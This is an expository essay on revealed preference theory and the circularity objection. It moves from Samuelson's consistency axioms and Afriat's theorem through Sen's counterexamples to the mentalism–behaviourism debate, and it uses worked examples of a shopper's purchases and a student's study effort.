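# Does the mental effort an agent chooses reveal what it values? Revealed preference and the circularity objection

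## What does it mean to read values off choices and effort?

Revealed preference is a method from economics for inferring how a person ranks her options from what she picks when alternatives are available. People use a loose version of it every day, and they often apply it to how hard someone is willing to think as well as to what she picks. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such inferences explain anything. If an observer knows a person's values only through her choices, explaining those choices by her values looks circular.

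A student says that her statistics exam matters to her. In the two weeks before it, most of her evenings are free, but she studies for only three hours in total. A sceptical observer concludes that she does not care about the exam. A sympathetic observer concludes that she does care, but finds it harder to concentrate for an hour than her classmates do. The observers agree about what she did but disagree about why, and another two weeks of the same behaviour would probably not settle the matter.

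Like the sceptical observer, most people trust behaviour over words. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, the psychologist Tom Stafford imagines a man who professes a love of classical music while his Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. The professed taste is a stated preference and the listening history is a revealed one, and most people would trust the history more. But Stafford thinks that behaviour misleads too, because it depends on what circumstances allow. He takes an example from a 2006 book by Tom Slee, in which a walker falls down a well in remote country and a companion offers to throw down a rope for $1,000,000. The walker has to pay, which shows a preference for losing the money over dying but no liking for the price. A revealed preference holds only relative to the options open at the time, and an observer who forgets what those were will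 read too much into it. The observer would interpret the student's three hours differently, for example, on learning that she had a night job.

### What Samuelson wanted

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the method in 1938 to address a problem of evidence. The economists who founded modern demand theory in the 1870s, including William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger, had explained what people buy by its utility, meaning felt pleasure and pain, which an outsider cannot observe. According to D. Wade Hands's *The Road to Rationalization*, economists then moved away from this view in steps. In the 1930s and 1940s they kept utility but reduced it to a ranking of better and worse, with no quantities of pleasure attached. A ranking is still in the buyer's head, though, and Samuelson proposed to do without that as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006)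 quotes his aim of "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

Samuelson replaced utility with a comparison of costs. Suppose a shopper buys only coffee, at £2 a bag, and bread, at £1 a loaf. She spends £12 on four bags and four loaves, though she could have bought two bags and seven loaves for £11. Samuelson infers that she prefers the basket she bought to the cheaper one.

The theory then needs to assume that she is consistent, meaning that she will buy the two-and-seven basket only when she cannot afford the four-and-four basket. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference, and it can be tested from prices and purchases without knowing what she is thinking. If coffee goes up to £4 and she has £15 to spend, the two-and-seven basket costs exactly £15 and the other costs £20, so she can switch without breaking the axiom. If instead coffee falls to £1, bread rises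 to £2, and she spends £16 on two bags and seven loaves when four of each would have cost £12, she has broken it, and no single ranking of the two baskets fits both purchases.

Ten years later Samuelson wrote that "the individual guinea-pig, by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided there is a consistent pattern to reveal. He credited Ian Little of Oxford with proving that, for two goods, enough well-chosen observations of prices and quantities trace out the equivalent of an indifference curve, the line that joins all the combinations a buyer ranks as equally good. He also supplied a second proof of his own. Economists had until then drawn such curves from a utility they could not observe, but now they could in principle derive them from records of prices and purchases.

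Historians disagree about whether Samuelson meant to abolish preferences or to find better evidence for them. Cohen (1995), in *Samuelson's operationalist-descriptivist thesis*, interprets him as redefining utility by the operation that measures it. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise describes the 1938 proposal as defining preference in terms of choice, with no reference to mental states, and adds that economists have largely not gone that far. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, examined what Samuelson wrote as a doctoral student at Harvard and found that from about the middle of 1938 he advocated ordinal utility, which ranks options. Moscati therefore calls the usual picture of the young Samuelson as a behaviourist misleading.

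Samuelson's later account supports a third reading. In his Nobel lecture, he remarked that physicists find it useful to describe Galileo's ball as rolling down the slope "as if" to minimise a certain quantity. Nobody supposes that the ball wants anything. He said that much of his early work, including the revealed-preference papers, was about why such descriptions are useful. His view of the mind is unclear, but he clearly wanted demand theory to rest on assumptions about things an observer can record.

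### Preference, value, utility, choice data, effort

Philosophers usually treat a preference as something mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Value here means how much an outcome matters to the agent. This definition leaves open whether value is anything beyond the agent's choices, because that is part of the dispute.

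Utility, in the modern sense, is a numerical summary of an agent's ranking of options, not a quantity of satisfaction that makes her choose. Her utility for X is higher than for Y exactly when she prefers X to Y. Suppose the student ranks a good mark above a free evening, and a free evening above a dull lecture. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 record this, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1, because only the order counts. Such numbers exist only if her ranking is complete (for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then she ranks X at least as high as Z).

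To learn how much the student values outcomes, and not just how she ranks them, an observer has to watch her choose among gambles, a technique that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. If she is indifferent between a free evening for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the good mark and a 40% chance of the dull lecture, then the free evening's value to her lies 60% of the way from the lecture's to the mark's. The zero and unit of this scale are still arbitrary, as they are for Celsius temperature, so it makes no sense to say that she values one thing twice as much as another. The difference between ranking and magnitude matters for effort because her ranking of outcomes does not determine how much effort any of them is worth to her.

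In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) represent choice data as pairs, each made up of a set of options and the item chosen from it, with nothing about the chooser's thoughts. A ranking rationalises the data if every chosen item ranks highest in its set. In their setting, where the observer knows what the agent would choose from every possible set, such a ranking exists exactly when removing options she would not have chosen never changes her choice. A student who picks the cinema from {study, cinema, sleep} but studying from {study, cinema} fails this condition, so no ranking fits her choices.

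Even data this thin depend on an assumption about how the chooser sees the options. Rubinstein and Salant describe a decision maker who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in an alphabetical pile. He chooses A without reading the files, because he likes to take whatever is on top. An observer would naturally conclude that he prefers candidate A.

Mental effort is the amount of attention, deliberation or cognitive control that an agent puts into a task when she could have put in more or less. She must be able to vary the amount, since someone who cannot concentrate any harder is not choosing how hard to concentrate. Effort cost is whatever makes her hold back, expressed in the same units as the value of the outcome. It could be a feeling of strain, boredom, or the other things she could have attended to.

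### Effort as evidence

The student can say that the exam matters without giving anything up. A choice can also involve almost no sacrifice. If someone offers her a good mark or a bad mark with no work required, she takes the good one, and the observer learns which she prefers but not by how much. Effort uses something up, and it comes in degrees. A classmate who spends ten evenings studying for the same exam has shown that she judged it at the time to be worth at least ten evenings. This is why people naturally trust effort more than talk. It also fits a more general argument. Rubinstein and Salant see no reason for an observer to record only the available options and the one chosen when other information is visible. Their example is the order in which a menu or a website lists its items. Hours of study are a similar kind of extra information.

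Samuelson's inference worked because the observer knew what the rejected basket would have cost. There is no comparable measure of how hard an hour of statistics is for the student. It is presumably harder for some people than for others, and harder for the same person on a Friday night than on a Monday morning. So three hours of study might reflect a low value and ordinary difficulty, as the sceptical observer assumes, or a high value and great difficulty, as the sympathetic observer assumes. The amount of effort is also uncertain, since three hours at a desk with the book open may contain forty minutes of attention. And the student may have stopped when she did because she believed, rightly or wrongly, that more studying would not raise her mark.

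Both observers can also defend their interpretation too easily, because each can account for any amount of neglect by changing an assumption. The sympathetic observer can assume that studying is harder for the student, and the sceptical observer can assume that the student values the exam less. Unless something else establishes either how hard studying is or how much the student values the exam, neither observer can be shown to be wrong.

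### Three claims about choice and value

People who defend or attack revealed preference often run together three claims that differ a good deal in strength.

1. The evidence claim: choices are evidence of what an agent values.
2. The exclusivity claim: choices are the only admissible evidence of what an agent values.
3. The identity claim: an agent's values are nothing but patterns in her choices.

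Almost everyone accepts the evidence claim. On this view, the student's three hours count against her caring, her statement counts in favour, and the observer weighs both with any other evidence, such as how she reacts to the result. John Harsanyi treated it as uncontroversial in 1955 that economists have two indicators of other people's utility, their actual choices and their expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

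The exclusivity claim excludes the second indicator. An observer who accepts it may still believe that the student has an inner attitude to the exam, but will look for evidence of it only in her other choices, such as whether she pays for a tutor or turns down a trip the day before. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer held in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that only choice behaviour should count in testing an economic theory. Dietrich and List reply in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016) that no science permanently fixes what counts as evidence. Physicists posited the Higgs boson and only later detected it, and economists could similarly come to use verbal reports or physiological measurements.

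The identity claim concerns what a value is, rather than what counts as evidence of one. Gul and Pesendorfer went this far as well. They held that the content of an economic theory consists entirely of its implications for choice, so two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On this view, if the sceptical and sympathetic observers agreed about what the student would do in every possible situation, including one where studying became easy for her, they would have nothing left to disagree about. The view has some appeal because most economists already consider it meaningless to ask which of two utility scales is the true one when they differ only in zero point and unit. The identity claim extends that attitude to every difference that doesn't affect choice.

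Dietrich and List think the identity claim confuses the evidence for a theory with its subject matter. Archaeologists use pots and pans as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Rubinstein and Salant support the objection with a deliberately extreme example, a man whose choices consistently minimise his own happiness because of a fault in how he decides. His choices fit a ranking, but that ranking is the reverse of his real preferences. A defender of the identity claim has to deny that he has any real preferences apart from that ranking. Francesco Guala takes an intermediate position. He argues that preferences are dispositions, rather than regularities in behaviour or mental states. These dispositions depend on the agent's beliefs and can have many different underlying causes, roughly as quite different materials can all be brittle.

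The circularity objection is older than any of this. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Murray Rothbard reports that the economist Alan Sweezy raised it against Irving Fisher's principle that each man acts as he desires. Sweezy's complaint was that the desire is supposed to produce the action, but we can only tell what the desire was from the action itself.

The circularity objection is strongest against the identity claim. Someone who holds that claim would say the student studied so little because she puts a low value on the exam. But on their view, putting a low value on the exam consists in studying this little and behaving similarly elsewhere, so the explanation partly restates what it was meant to explain. The exclusivity claim is less vulnerable, because an observer can estimate the value from one set of choices and use it to explain another. Someone who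 holds only the evidence claim can also estimate the value from evidence other than choices.

The last two positions differ less when the evidence is effort. In a shop, the defender of exclusivity can observe prices as well as purchases, but the student's three hours must serve as evidence of both how much she values the exam and how burdensome she finds studying.

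## Is it circular to infer values from choices?

The best-known version of the circularity objection comes from the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson. In *Economic Philosophy* (1962), she examined how "metaphysical propositions, without any logical content" can still influence what people think and do, and utility was one of her examples. Economists had described utility as the quality in goods that makes people want to buy them, and their evidence that goods have this quality was that people want to buy them. She called the circularity "impregnable". If a shopper buys coffee instead of bread, the purchase proves that coffee had more utility for her, but buying bread would have proved the reverse, so no purchase could count against the theory. Robinson also considered labour-time, which earlier economists had treated as the source of value, to be metaphysical, so her complaint was not only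 about values inferred from choice.

Samuelson's method seems to avoid the circularity, since he proposed to drop utility and keep only the purchases. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, traces the philosophical debate about whether this works to the economist Amartya Sen's article *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Sen argues that a choice can reveal a preference only if the chooser has some inner state for it to reveal. Even then, we can't assume that her choice expresses that state, because people sometimes choose strategically. For example, a voter may abandon her favorite candidate for one who can win.

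A theorist who accepts this must define "preference". If a preference is something behind the choice, the theorist needs a reason to think the choice is a good guide to it. If "preference" is just another name for the choice, then "people choose what they prefer" means only that people choose what they choose.

Alan Sweezy made almost exactly this objection to Fisher in 1934. According to Rothbard, Sweezy thought that "each individual acts as he desires" had to be either a testable psychological claim or an empty one, equivalent to "each individual acts as he acts". Rothbard replied that it is neither. He argued that human action differs from the movement of stones and planets because desires and ends motivate it. We therefore know, before looking at a particular action, that some desire lay behind it, and we can use the action to find out which.

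### Where the circle lies

Critics who call revealed preference circular may be objecting to a definition, to a use of evidence, or to an explanation.

The circularity objection applies to a definition on which "she values coffee more than bread" just means "she chose coffee over bread". Some economists come close to defining value this way. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, quotes Gul and Pesendorfer as saying that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes the preference ordering in revealed preference theory as only a formal representation of choice.

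How serious this objection is depends on whether a preference is defined as a single choice or a pattern of choices. If it is a single choice, then everyone always does what she prefers, and the claim that she does so is empty. If it is a pattern, so that preferring coffee to bread means choosing coffee whenever both are available, then an agent may or may not have one. Someone who takes coffee on some days and bread on others, for no discernible reason, has no such preference. A theorist can therefore define preferences by choices and still make a claim that could be false, because an agent's choices may not follow the pattern.

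The complaint about evidence applies even to people who think values are real mental states. An observer sees the student study for three hours, infers that she puts a low value on the exam, explains the three hours by that low value, and then cites the three hours as confirmation. Inferring a cause from its effect is legitimate, and a doctor who infers measles from a rash can then explain the rash by the measles. But the rash was her reason for the diagnosis, so it cannot also confirm it. To test the diagnosis, she has to look for something else, such as a fever or white spots inside the cheeks. The student's observer has only one observation and can set the one unknown value wherever he likes, so he was bound to find a value that fits.

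The complaint about explanation is that if a value is just a pattern of choices, it cannot explain those choices, however well an observer has established the pattern. This complaint needs separate treatment because it could still hold even if the other two complaints were answered well.

Rothbard has an answer to the complaint about definition. The Mises Institute's *Misunderstanding Demonstrated Preference*, a later defence of his view, points out that the view "isn't a claim about the meaning of 'preference'". Rothbard thinks that desires are real and move people to act. But he doesn't answer the complaint about evidence. If his argument is right, some desire lay behind the action, but the action is still the only evidence of which desire it was. If a man spends an hour at a concert when he could have seen a film, Rothbard deduces that he ranked the concert higher, and no further fact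 about the man could show that the deduction is wrong. Rothbard would not regard this as a weakness, because he held that economics deduces truths from axioms we already know, and that only people who apply the methods of physics to human action would expect anything else. Someone who wants to learn about the student from what she does will need more than Rothbard's deduction.

### How one choice restricts another

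An observer can answer the objection about evidence by looking at more than one choice. The values he infers from some choices rule out certain others, which the agent may turn out to make anyway.

Suppose coffee costs £2 a bag and bread £1 a loaf, and a shopper spends £5 on two bags and one loaf. One bag and two loaves would have cost her £4, so the observer infers that she prefers the basket she bought. The next week the prices swap, and she again has £5. If she buys whole bags and loaves and spends all her money, she can have five bags and no bread, three bags and one loaf, or one bag and two loaves. She passed over the last of these the week before, and the basket she preferred to it now costs only £4. The observer can therefore predict, before she reaches the till, that she will not buy one bag and two loaves, and if she does, he was wrong about something.

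He can't save his account by supposing that she likes the two baskets equally, provided that she prefers more to less. In the first week she could have bought one bag and three loaves for her £5, but she took two bags and one loaf. She therefore likes that basket at least as much as one bag and three loaves, which she must like better than one bag and two. So she strictly prefers the basket with more coffee. In the second week she could have bought three bags and one loaf, so by the same reasoning she strictly prefers the basket with more bread. No fixed ranking can place each basket above the other. The argument needs the assumption that she prefers more to less, because any purchases would be consistent with a shopper who was indifferent between all baskets, large and small.

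Economists write p₁ for the prices in the first week and x₁ for the basket she bought then. The product p₁·x₁ is what she spent (£5), and p₁·x₂ is what the second week's basket would have cost at the first week's prices (£4). In this notation the weak axiom, which Samuelson's method relies on, is:

If x₁ and x₂ are different baskets and p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, then p₂·x₁ > p₂·x₂.

Under the axiom, the shopper may buy the basket she passed over only when she can't afford the one she preferred. She breaks it because, at the second set of prices, the basket she preferred would have cost only £4 (p₂·x₁), and she spent £5 on the other (p₂·x₂).

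The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, and some inconsistencies only show up over three or more. Suppose the shopper has £2 a week and buys one item each time:

| | Coffee | Bread | Tea | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2 | £1 | £3 | Coffee |
| Week 2 | £3 | £2 | £1 | Bread |
| Week 3 | £1 | £3 | £2 | Tea |

She bought coffee when she could have bought bread, bread when she could have bought tea, and tea when she could have bought coffee. No two of these weekly purchases violate the weak axiom. When she bought bread, for example, she couldn't afford coffee. But the three purchases together form a cycle, so no ranking fits them all.

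The generalised axiom of revealed preference catches circles of any length. Suppose she bought x₁ when x₂ cost no more, x₂ when x₃ cost no more, and so on down to xₙ. Then when she bought xₙ, the basket at the top of the chain must not have been cheaper:

pₙ·x₁ ≥ pₙ·xₙ.

In the third week coffee cost £1 and the tea she bought cost £2, so she breaks this axiom. In another respect the generalised axiom is more lenient than the weak axiom, because it allows for ties. If coffee and bread both cost £1, and she spends £3 on two bags of coffee and one loaf one week, then £3 on one bag and two loaves the next, she breaks the weak axiom. But she may like the two baskets equally, so the generalised axiom permits both choices.

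Sydney Afriat published the central theorem about such records in 1967, and Hal Varian restated the condition in 1982 as the generalised axiom. A finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function for which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.) The theorem comes with a set of inequalities that an observer can check by hand. For each purchase j he looks for a number uⱼ, representing how good the basket was, and a positive number λⱼ, representing what an extra pound was worth to her at the time. For every pair of purchases these must satisfy

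uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ × pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ).

The right-hand side is the extra money that basket i would have cost when she bought basket j, converted into units of value. If basket i was better than basket j by more than that, she should have bought basket i.

In the example where the prices of coffee and bread swapped, the basket she turned down was £1 cheaper each time. The inequalities become u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂. Since both λs are positive, each basket has to be worse than the other, which is impossible. Suppose instead that she had bought three bags and one loaf in the second week. Then u₂ − u₁ ≤ 2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂. The values u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1 satisfy these inequalities if both λs are 1, but so do u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 7 if λ₁ is 4 and λ₂ is 1. We can therefore infer from her purchases that she ranks the second basket higher, but not by how much.

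So the reasoning Robinson called circular can be tested once there are several purchases to compare. Those purchases can show that no utility function of this kind exists, which would refute the theory that one does.

### How easily could the shopper have failed?

The risk varies a great deal. Whatever the shopper buys in the first week, some ranking puts it on top, so for a single purchase the risk is zero and Robinson was right about that case.

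Two purchases may be only a slightly better test. When the prices swapped, the shopper could spend exactly £5 on any of three whole-number baskets each week, which makes nine combinations over the two weeks. Only one of the nine breaks the weak axiom. A shopper who picked her baskets by rolling a die would have an eight in nine chance of passing, and about a 31% chance of passing every time if the observer repeated the exercise with ten different pairs of goods. Before concluding from consistent purchases that a shopper has stable preferences, an observer should work out how often someone with no preferences would have done as well.

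Some records could not have failed the consistency test. Suppose the shopper gets a better job between the two weeks and has £20 to spend in the second. Anything she buys with the full £20 would have cost at least £10 at the first week's prices, the minimum being for ten loaves of bread, and she had only £5 that week. Her second week's purchases therefore cannot conflict with her first week's. The same thing can happen over longer periods whenever incomes rise much faster than prices. If people could not have afforded each year's purchases the year before, even twenty years of consistent choices would not be evidence of anything.

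A violation can also occur because the shopper's tastes have changed. This was Rothbard's main objection to Samuelson, and he took it from his teacher Ludwig von Mises. Rothbard called someone consistent if her ranking at a given moment is transitive, and constant if she keeps the same ranking over time. Samuelson's comparisons use purchases made at different times, so they need constancy, and Rothbard saw nothing irrational in a person who changes her mind. He quoted an economist named Kennedy, who supported the method but asked "in what respectable science" anyone would accept the assumption for a moment. Kennedy kept the assumption because he thought utility theory would be useless without it.

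Rothbard was right that constancy is an extra assumption. To avoid it, he inferred from an action only part of the agent's ranking at that moment, but this gives up the reply to the circularity objection. If a shopper's tastes can change in any way between purchases, no purchase rules out any other, and the observer must again infer a value from each choice separately.

It seems better to treat constant tastes as part of what the observer is testing. He can make constancy more plausible by shortening the gap between choices. An experimenter can give a person fifty budgets in an hour and let her keep what she chose from one of them, picked at random, and few people's tastes in coffee change several times in an hour. The observer can also check what a change in tastes would imply for later purchases. If the shopper now likes coffee less, she should still buy mostly bread in the third week,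 when coffee goes back to £2 and bread to £1. If she goes back to two bags and one loaf, he has to suppose that her tastes changed and then changed back. He can always suppose this, but each new change explains only one purchase and doesn't help him predict any others.

### Redescribing the options

The most awkward escape route is to keep the agent's tastes fixed and redescribe her options. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave an early example in 1957. A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant is offered steak or fish and orders fish. When the waiter returns to say that there are also frog's legs and fried snails, the customer switches to steak. He seems to prefer both fish to steak and steak to fish, but he trusts only good restaurants to cook steak, and in his experience only good restaurants serve snails.

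Sen gave another example in 1993. A party guest choosing fruit from a tray of several pears and one apple takes a pear. He would have taken an apple if there had been two, but he thinks it rude to take the last one.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that these cases differ in whether what the person cares about can be described without mentioning the other options. The diner cares about the quality of his steak, which he could describe without mentioning the menu, since he uses the menu only as evidence of that quality. The guest cares about not taking the last apple, which can't be described without mentioning what else is on the tray.

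The difference affects how seriously to take the inconsistency. Baccelli discusses a similar case, also Sen's, in which someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines when the acquaintance offers cocaine as well. Baccelli observes that the inconsistency depends on the order of events. If the acquaintance first offers cocaine and then withdraws the offer, the person will still decline the tea, because he still knows what sort of company he would be in. His choices conflict only if he learns something between them. The order makes no difference for the polite guest, since he can see the whole tray each time.

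Neither man seems irrational, and in both cases the obvious response is to describe the options more fully. The diner chose first between fish and a steak of doubtful quality, and then between fish and a steak that was probably good. The guest turned down the last apple but would have accepted an apple that wasn't the last. Under these descriptions, each man's choices fit a ranking.

But an observer who may do this whenever he likes can remove any inconsistency. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that if the description of each option includes the entire menu, violating the axioms becomes logically impossible, because no option ever appears on two menus and so no two choices can conflict. An apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears is then a different option from an apple from a tray with two apples and ten pears. For the shopper, two bags of coffee and a loaf in a week when coffee costs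 £2 would be a different option from the same basket in a week when it costs £1. Any purchases she might have made would then fit a ranking, so inferring her values from them would be circular again.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose that the observer specify, for each option and each pair of menus, whether choosing it from one menu counts as the same act as choosing it from the other. Treating every pair as the same gives the standard theory, while treating every pair as different gives a theory that fits any choices. Most of the argument is about the cases in between. For example, the observer might say that taking an apple is the same act whenever at least one apple remains, and a different act when it is the last. The guest's choices are then consistent, but they would still be inconsistent if he took a pear from a tray of two apples and ten pears, and an apple from a tray of three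 apples and ten pears.

Where the observer draws the line depends on what he thinks the agent cares about, and he can't learn that from the original choices. He needs to know that the guest cares about manners and what counts as manners. Sen drew a similar conclusion from his examples in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, who had built a formal model of choice under social norms, thought that models like theirs were compatible with Sen's criticism. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that such models reinforce it, since an observer can't set one up without knowing the agent's concerns.

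Baccelli reaches a similar view by a different argument. He separates two claims in Sen's article. The first is that every formal condition of consistency has reasonable exceptions, and the second is that a condition is compelling only given assumptions about what the agent prefers. Baccelli doubts the first claim because Sen's exceptions tend to disappear once the options are described correctly. But knowing which description is correct requires an assumption about preferences, so his reason for doubting the first claim supports the second.

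This is a problem for the exclusivity claim, that choices are the only admissible evidence of what an agent values. A defender of that claim can't ask the guest why he took a pear, but can look at his other choices. If manners explain the pear, the guest should take the last apple when he is alone in his own kitchen. If he no longer likes apples, he should leave it there too. So the objection doesn't defeat the exclusivity claim, but the observer needs many more choices and must also describe each one.

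### What fixing the descriptions in advance achieves

The observer can guard against convenient redescription by deciding what counts as the same option before he looks at the choices. He might decide, for example, to treat coffee as the same good in any week and at any price. The shopper's two purchases then count against his account of her values, and he can't say that the second week's coffee was a different good because she was expecting guests. He may still suspect that the guests made a difference, but he has to test this as a new hypothesis on new purchases, for example by checking whether she buys the same way the next time she has guests.

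Bossert and Suzumura's model shows that a theory can include a norm and still make definite predictions. The model treats options that the norm forbids as if they were unavailable. A guest who never takes the last fruit of its kind should therefore choose the same thing from a tray with ten pears and one apple as from a tray with only ten pears. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that this is too strict, because norms are only one of the things that people care about. Someone who adores mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may well take the last one on the tray. The objection is reasonable, but a prediction that is sometimes false answers the charge of circularity better than an account that no choice could contradict.

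Fixing the descriptions doesn't show that they are correct. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that if the choices break an axiom, either the observer's descriptions fail to capture what the agent cares about, or her choices are incoherent given what she cares about, or both. He can't tell which from the violation. There is no limit to what an agent might care about, so he can never be certain that he has included everything. They therefore reject both the view that inconsistency proves irrationality and the view that some hidden concern must always explain it. The observer can conclude only that, if his information about her concerns is correct and complete, the agent is incoherent.

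Other sciences face the same problem. A physicist whose prediction fails can also blame the instrument, so physicists calibrate their instruments independently. This is harder in the study of choice only because an agent's concerns are more difficult to check independently than a thermometer is.

An incorrect description of the options can also pass a test of consistency. Rubinstein and Salant's decision maker takes whichever file is on top of an alphabetical pile. If an observer describes his options as candidates, his choices will be perfectly consistent, because he always picks the candidate whose name comes first in the alphabet. The observer would then have a ranking of candidates that has nothing to do with what the man thinks of them. More choices from alphabetical piles would never expose the mistake. The observer would have to shuffle the pile, and would think to do so only after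 considering that the man might care about position.

The student's evenings raise the same difficulty. Suppose she turns down a paid café shift on Monday to study, then accepts an identical shift on Friday and doesn't study. She is inconsistent if an hour of statistics is the same option on both days, but may not be if an hour of statistics when tired is a different option. A sympathetic observer will want to say that she was tired on Friday. For this to be more than an excuse, he has to define "tired" beforehand, perhaps as having slept less than six hours the night before, and accept that she would also take the shift on a Monday if she had slept badly.

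## Can preferences defined by choice explain choice?

Suppose an observer has settled how to describe the options, recorded many purchases, and found a ranking that fits them all. He now has good evidence that the shopper prefers coffee to bread. It is a further question whether this preference explains why she buys coffee. The question is hard for anyone who accepts the identity claim, that an agent's values are nothing but patterns in her choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, calls the difficulty the no-self-explanation objection. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

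1. "She prefers coffee to bread" means only that she would choose coffee over bread.
2. Economists explain her choice of coffee by saying that she prefers it.
3. Nothing explains itself.
4. So the economists' explanation fails.

This is slightly unfair, because a pattern covers more than one purchase. If we know that the shopper regularly chooses coffee, we know that Tuesday's purchase was not a fluke. But that purchase is part of the pattern, and the pattern doesn't explain why she buys coffee at all.

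Most philosophers of economics reject premise 1. They hold a view called mentalism, according to which a preference is a state of the agent that leads to her choices and is distinct from them. Behaviourists about preference accept premise 1, so they have to find fault with another part of the argument.

### Choices mislead when beliefs are false

The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences, as economists use the word, are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank alternatives, subjective because they rank them as the agent understands them, and total because they include everything that affects her choice except her beliefs and constraints. Ordinary usage is narrower. A woman who has promised to visit her uncle might say she would prefer to stay at home but has to go. In Hausman's sense she prefers to go, because the promise counts towards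 her ranking.

Hausman bases this on how economists use preferences. They assume that an agent never picks an option when she knows that one she ranks higher is available. If a promise could change her choice without changing her ranking, the assumption would fail, so her ranking has to take the promise into account. The assumption also depends on what she knows, which is the basis of Hausman's main argument against behaviourism.

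Guala gives the example of Tony and Vincent, who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli on a night when its rival, Pizza Vesuvio, is also open. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but believes it is closed. An observer who records only which restaurants are open and where each man eats will have identical data for both, and will infer that both prefer Bella Napoli. The observer will then predict that Tony will go there again tomorrow, which will be wrong if Tony discovers that Vesuvio is open. More data of the same kind may not help, because if Tony never discovers this, he can eat at Bella Napoli every night for a month and his choices will pass every test of consistency.

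Tony and Vincent make the same choices but have different preferences, so a preference must be something other than a choice. It leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs.

A behaviourist might try to infer Tony's belief from his choices too, by letting him choose between a bet that pays £10 if Vesuvio is closed and one that pays £10 if it is open. If Tony chooses the first, he presumably thinks Vesuvio is more likely to be closed, but this follows only if he prefers having £10 to not having it. Guala concludes that the behaviourist is stuck in a circle, because he needs to know Tony's preferences to infer his beliefs, and vice versa. That conclusion may be too strong, because the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that, on certain assumptions, a rich enough set of consistent choices among gambles determines an agent's probabilities and utilities together. But Savage assumed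 that the agent sees each gamble as the theorist describes it, and in the restaurant case Tony doesn't see the options as the observer does.

Hausman adds that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter prefers that one candidate win, but the result isn't up to her, and a player in a game has to rank outcomes that only her opponent can bring about. The voter's past votes between two candidates help predict how she will vote between two new ones only so far as they are evidence of what she thinks of the new candidates' policies and personalities.

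Treating preferences as mental states does not by itself answer the circularity objection. "She chose it because she preferred it" explains almost nothing even if the preference is a mental state, since on Hausman's account preferences already include every motive that could affect the choice. The explanation becomes informative when the agent's ranking of her actions follows from how she ranks their consequences and how likely she thinks each consequence is. Tony went to Bella Napoli because he wanted a pizza, liked Vesuvio best, and thought it was closed. An observer can check each part separately, for example by telling Tony that Vesuvio is open.

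Erik Angner objected that Hausman's account commits economists to a theory of how preferences arise, in which people laboriously weigh every consideration. Angner pointed out that leading post-war economists refused to say where preferences come from. Hausman replied that a ranking is total if no other motive affects the choice, even if the agent hasn't thought hard about it. Such a ranking can rest on a whim, and the agent may abandon it on reflection. He granted that some post-war economists had tried to keep the mind out of their theories, but he thought they were mistaken about what their own practice required.

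### Putting the belief into the option

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists have to know something about an agent's beliefs, but only to describe her options. If Tony thinks the restaurant Vesuvio is closed, it isn't one of his options. Picking Bella Napoli is then no evidence of how he ranks the two, and an observer who describes his options properly won't wrongly conclude that he prefers Bella Napoli. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism, and she thinks preferences themselves can still be patterns of choice.

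She sets two conditions on describing options. The description must fit what the agent believes about her actions and their consequences. It must also include any feature that affects the agent's choice, meaning that she would choose differently if she believed it was absent. In one example, a woman drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, because she has an important meeting that day and wants to stay calm. The economist should distinguish tea before an important meeting from tea on an ordinary day, but he can ignore the colour of the cup. He doesn't have to know why the meeting makes a difference.

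Hausman replies that on this proposal Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice. Vincent chose Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio, while Tony chose it believing that he couldn't. Nobody can tell these choices apart by watching the men walk in, so they aren't the observable choices a behaviourist wanted to rely on. This is a serious problem for someone like the young Samuelson of the textbooks, but less so for Thoma, who doesn't claim that economists can do without beliefs. An economist could ask Tony whether he thinks Vesuvio is open.

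Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, raises a different objection, to the condition about features that affect choice. The description should include the meeting but not the colour of the cup, and Beck thinks the obvious reason is that the woman cares about her nerves and not about the colour. If so, Thoma's rule picks out the same features as a rule to include whatever the agent's preferences respond to. The two rules would differ only in wording, and Thoma's would rely on the motives she wanted to leave out.

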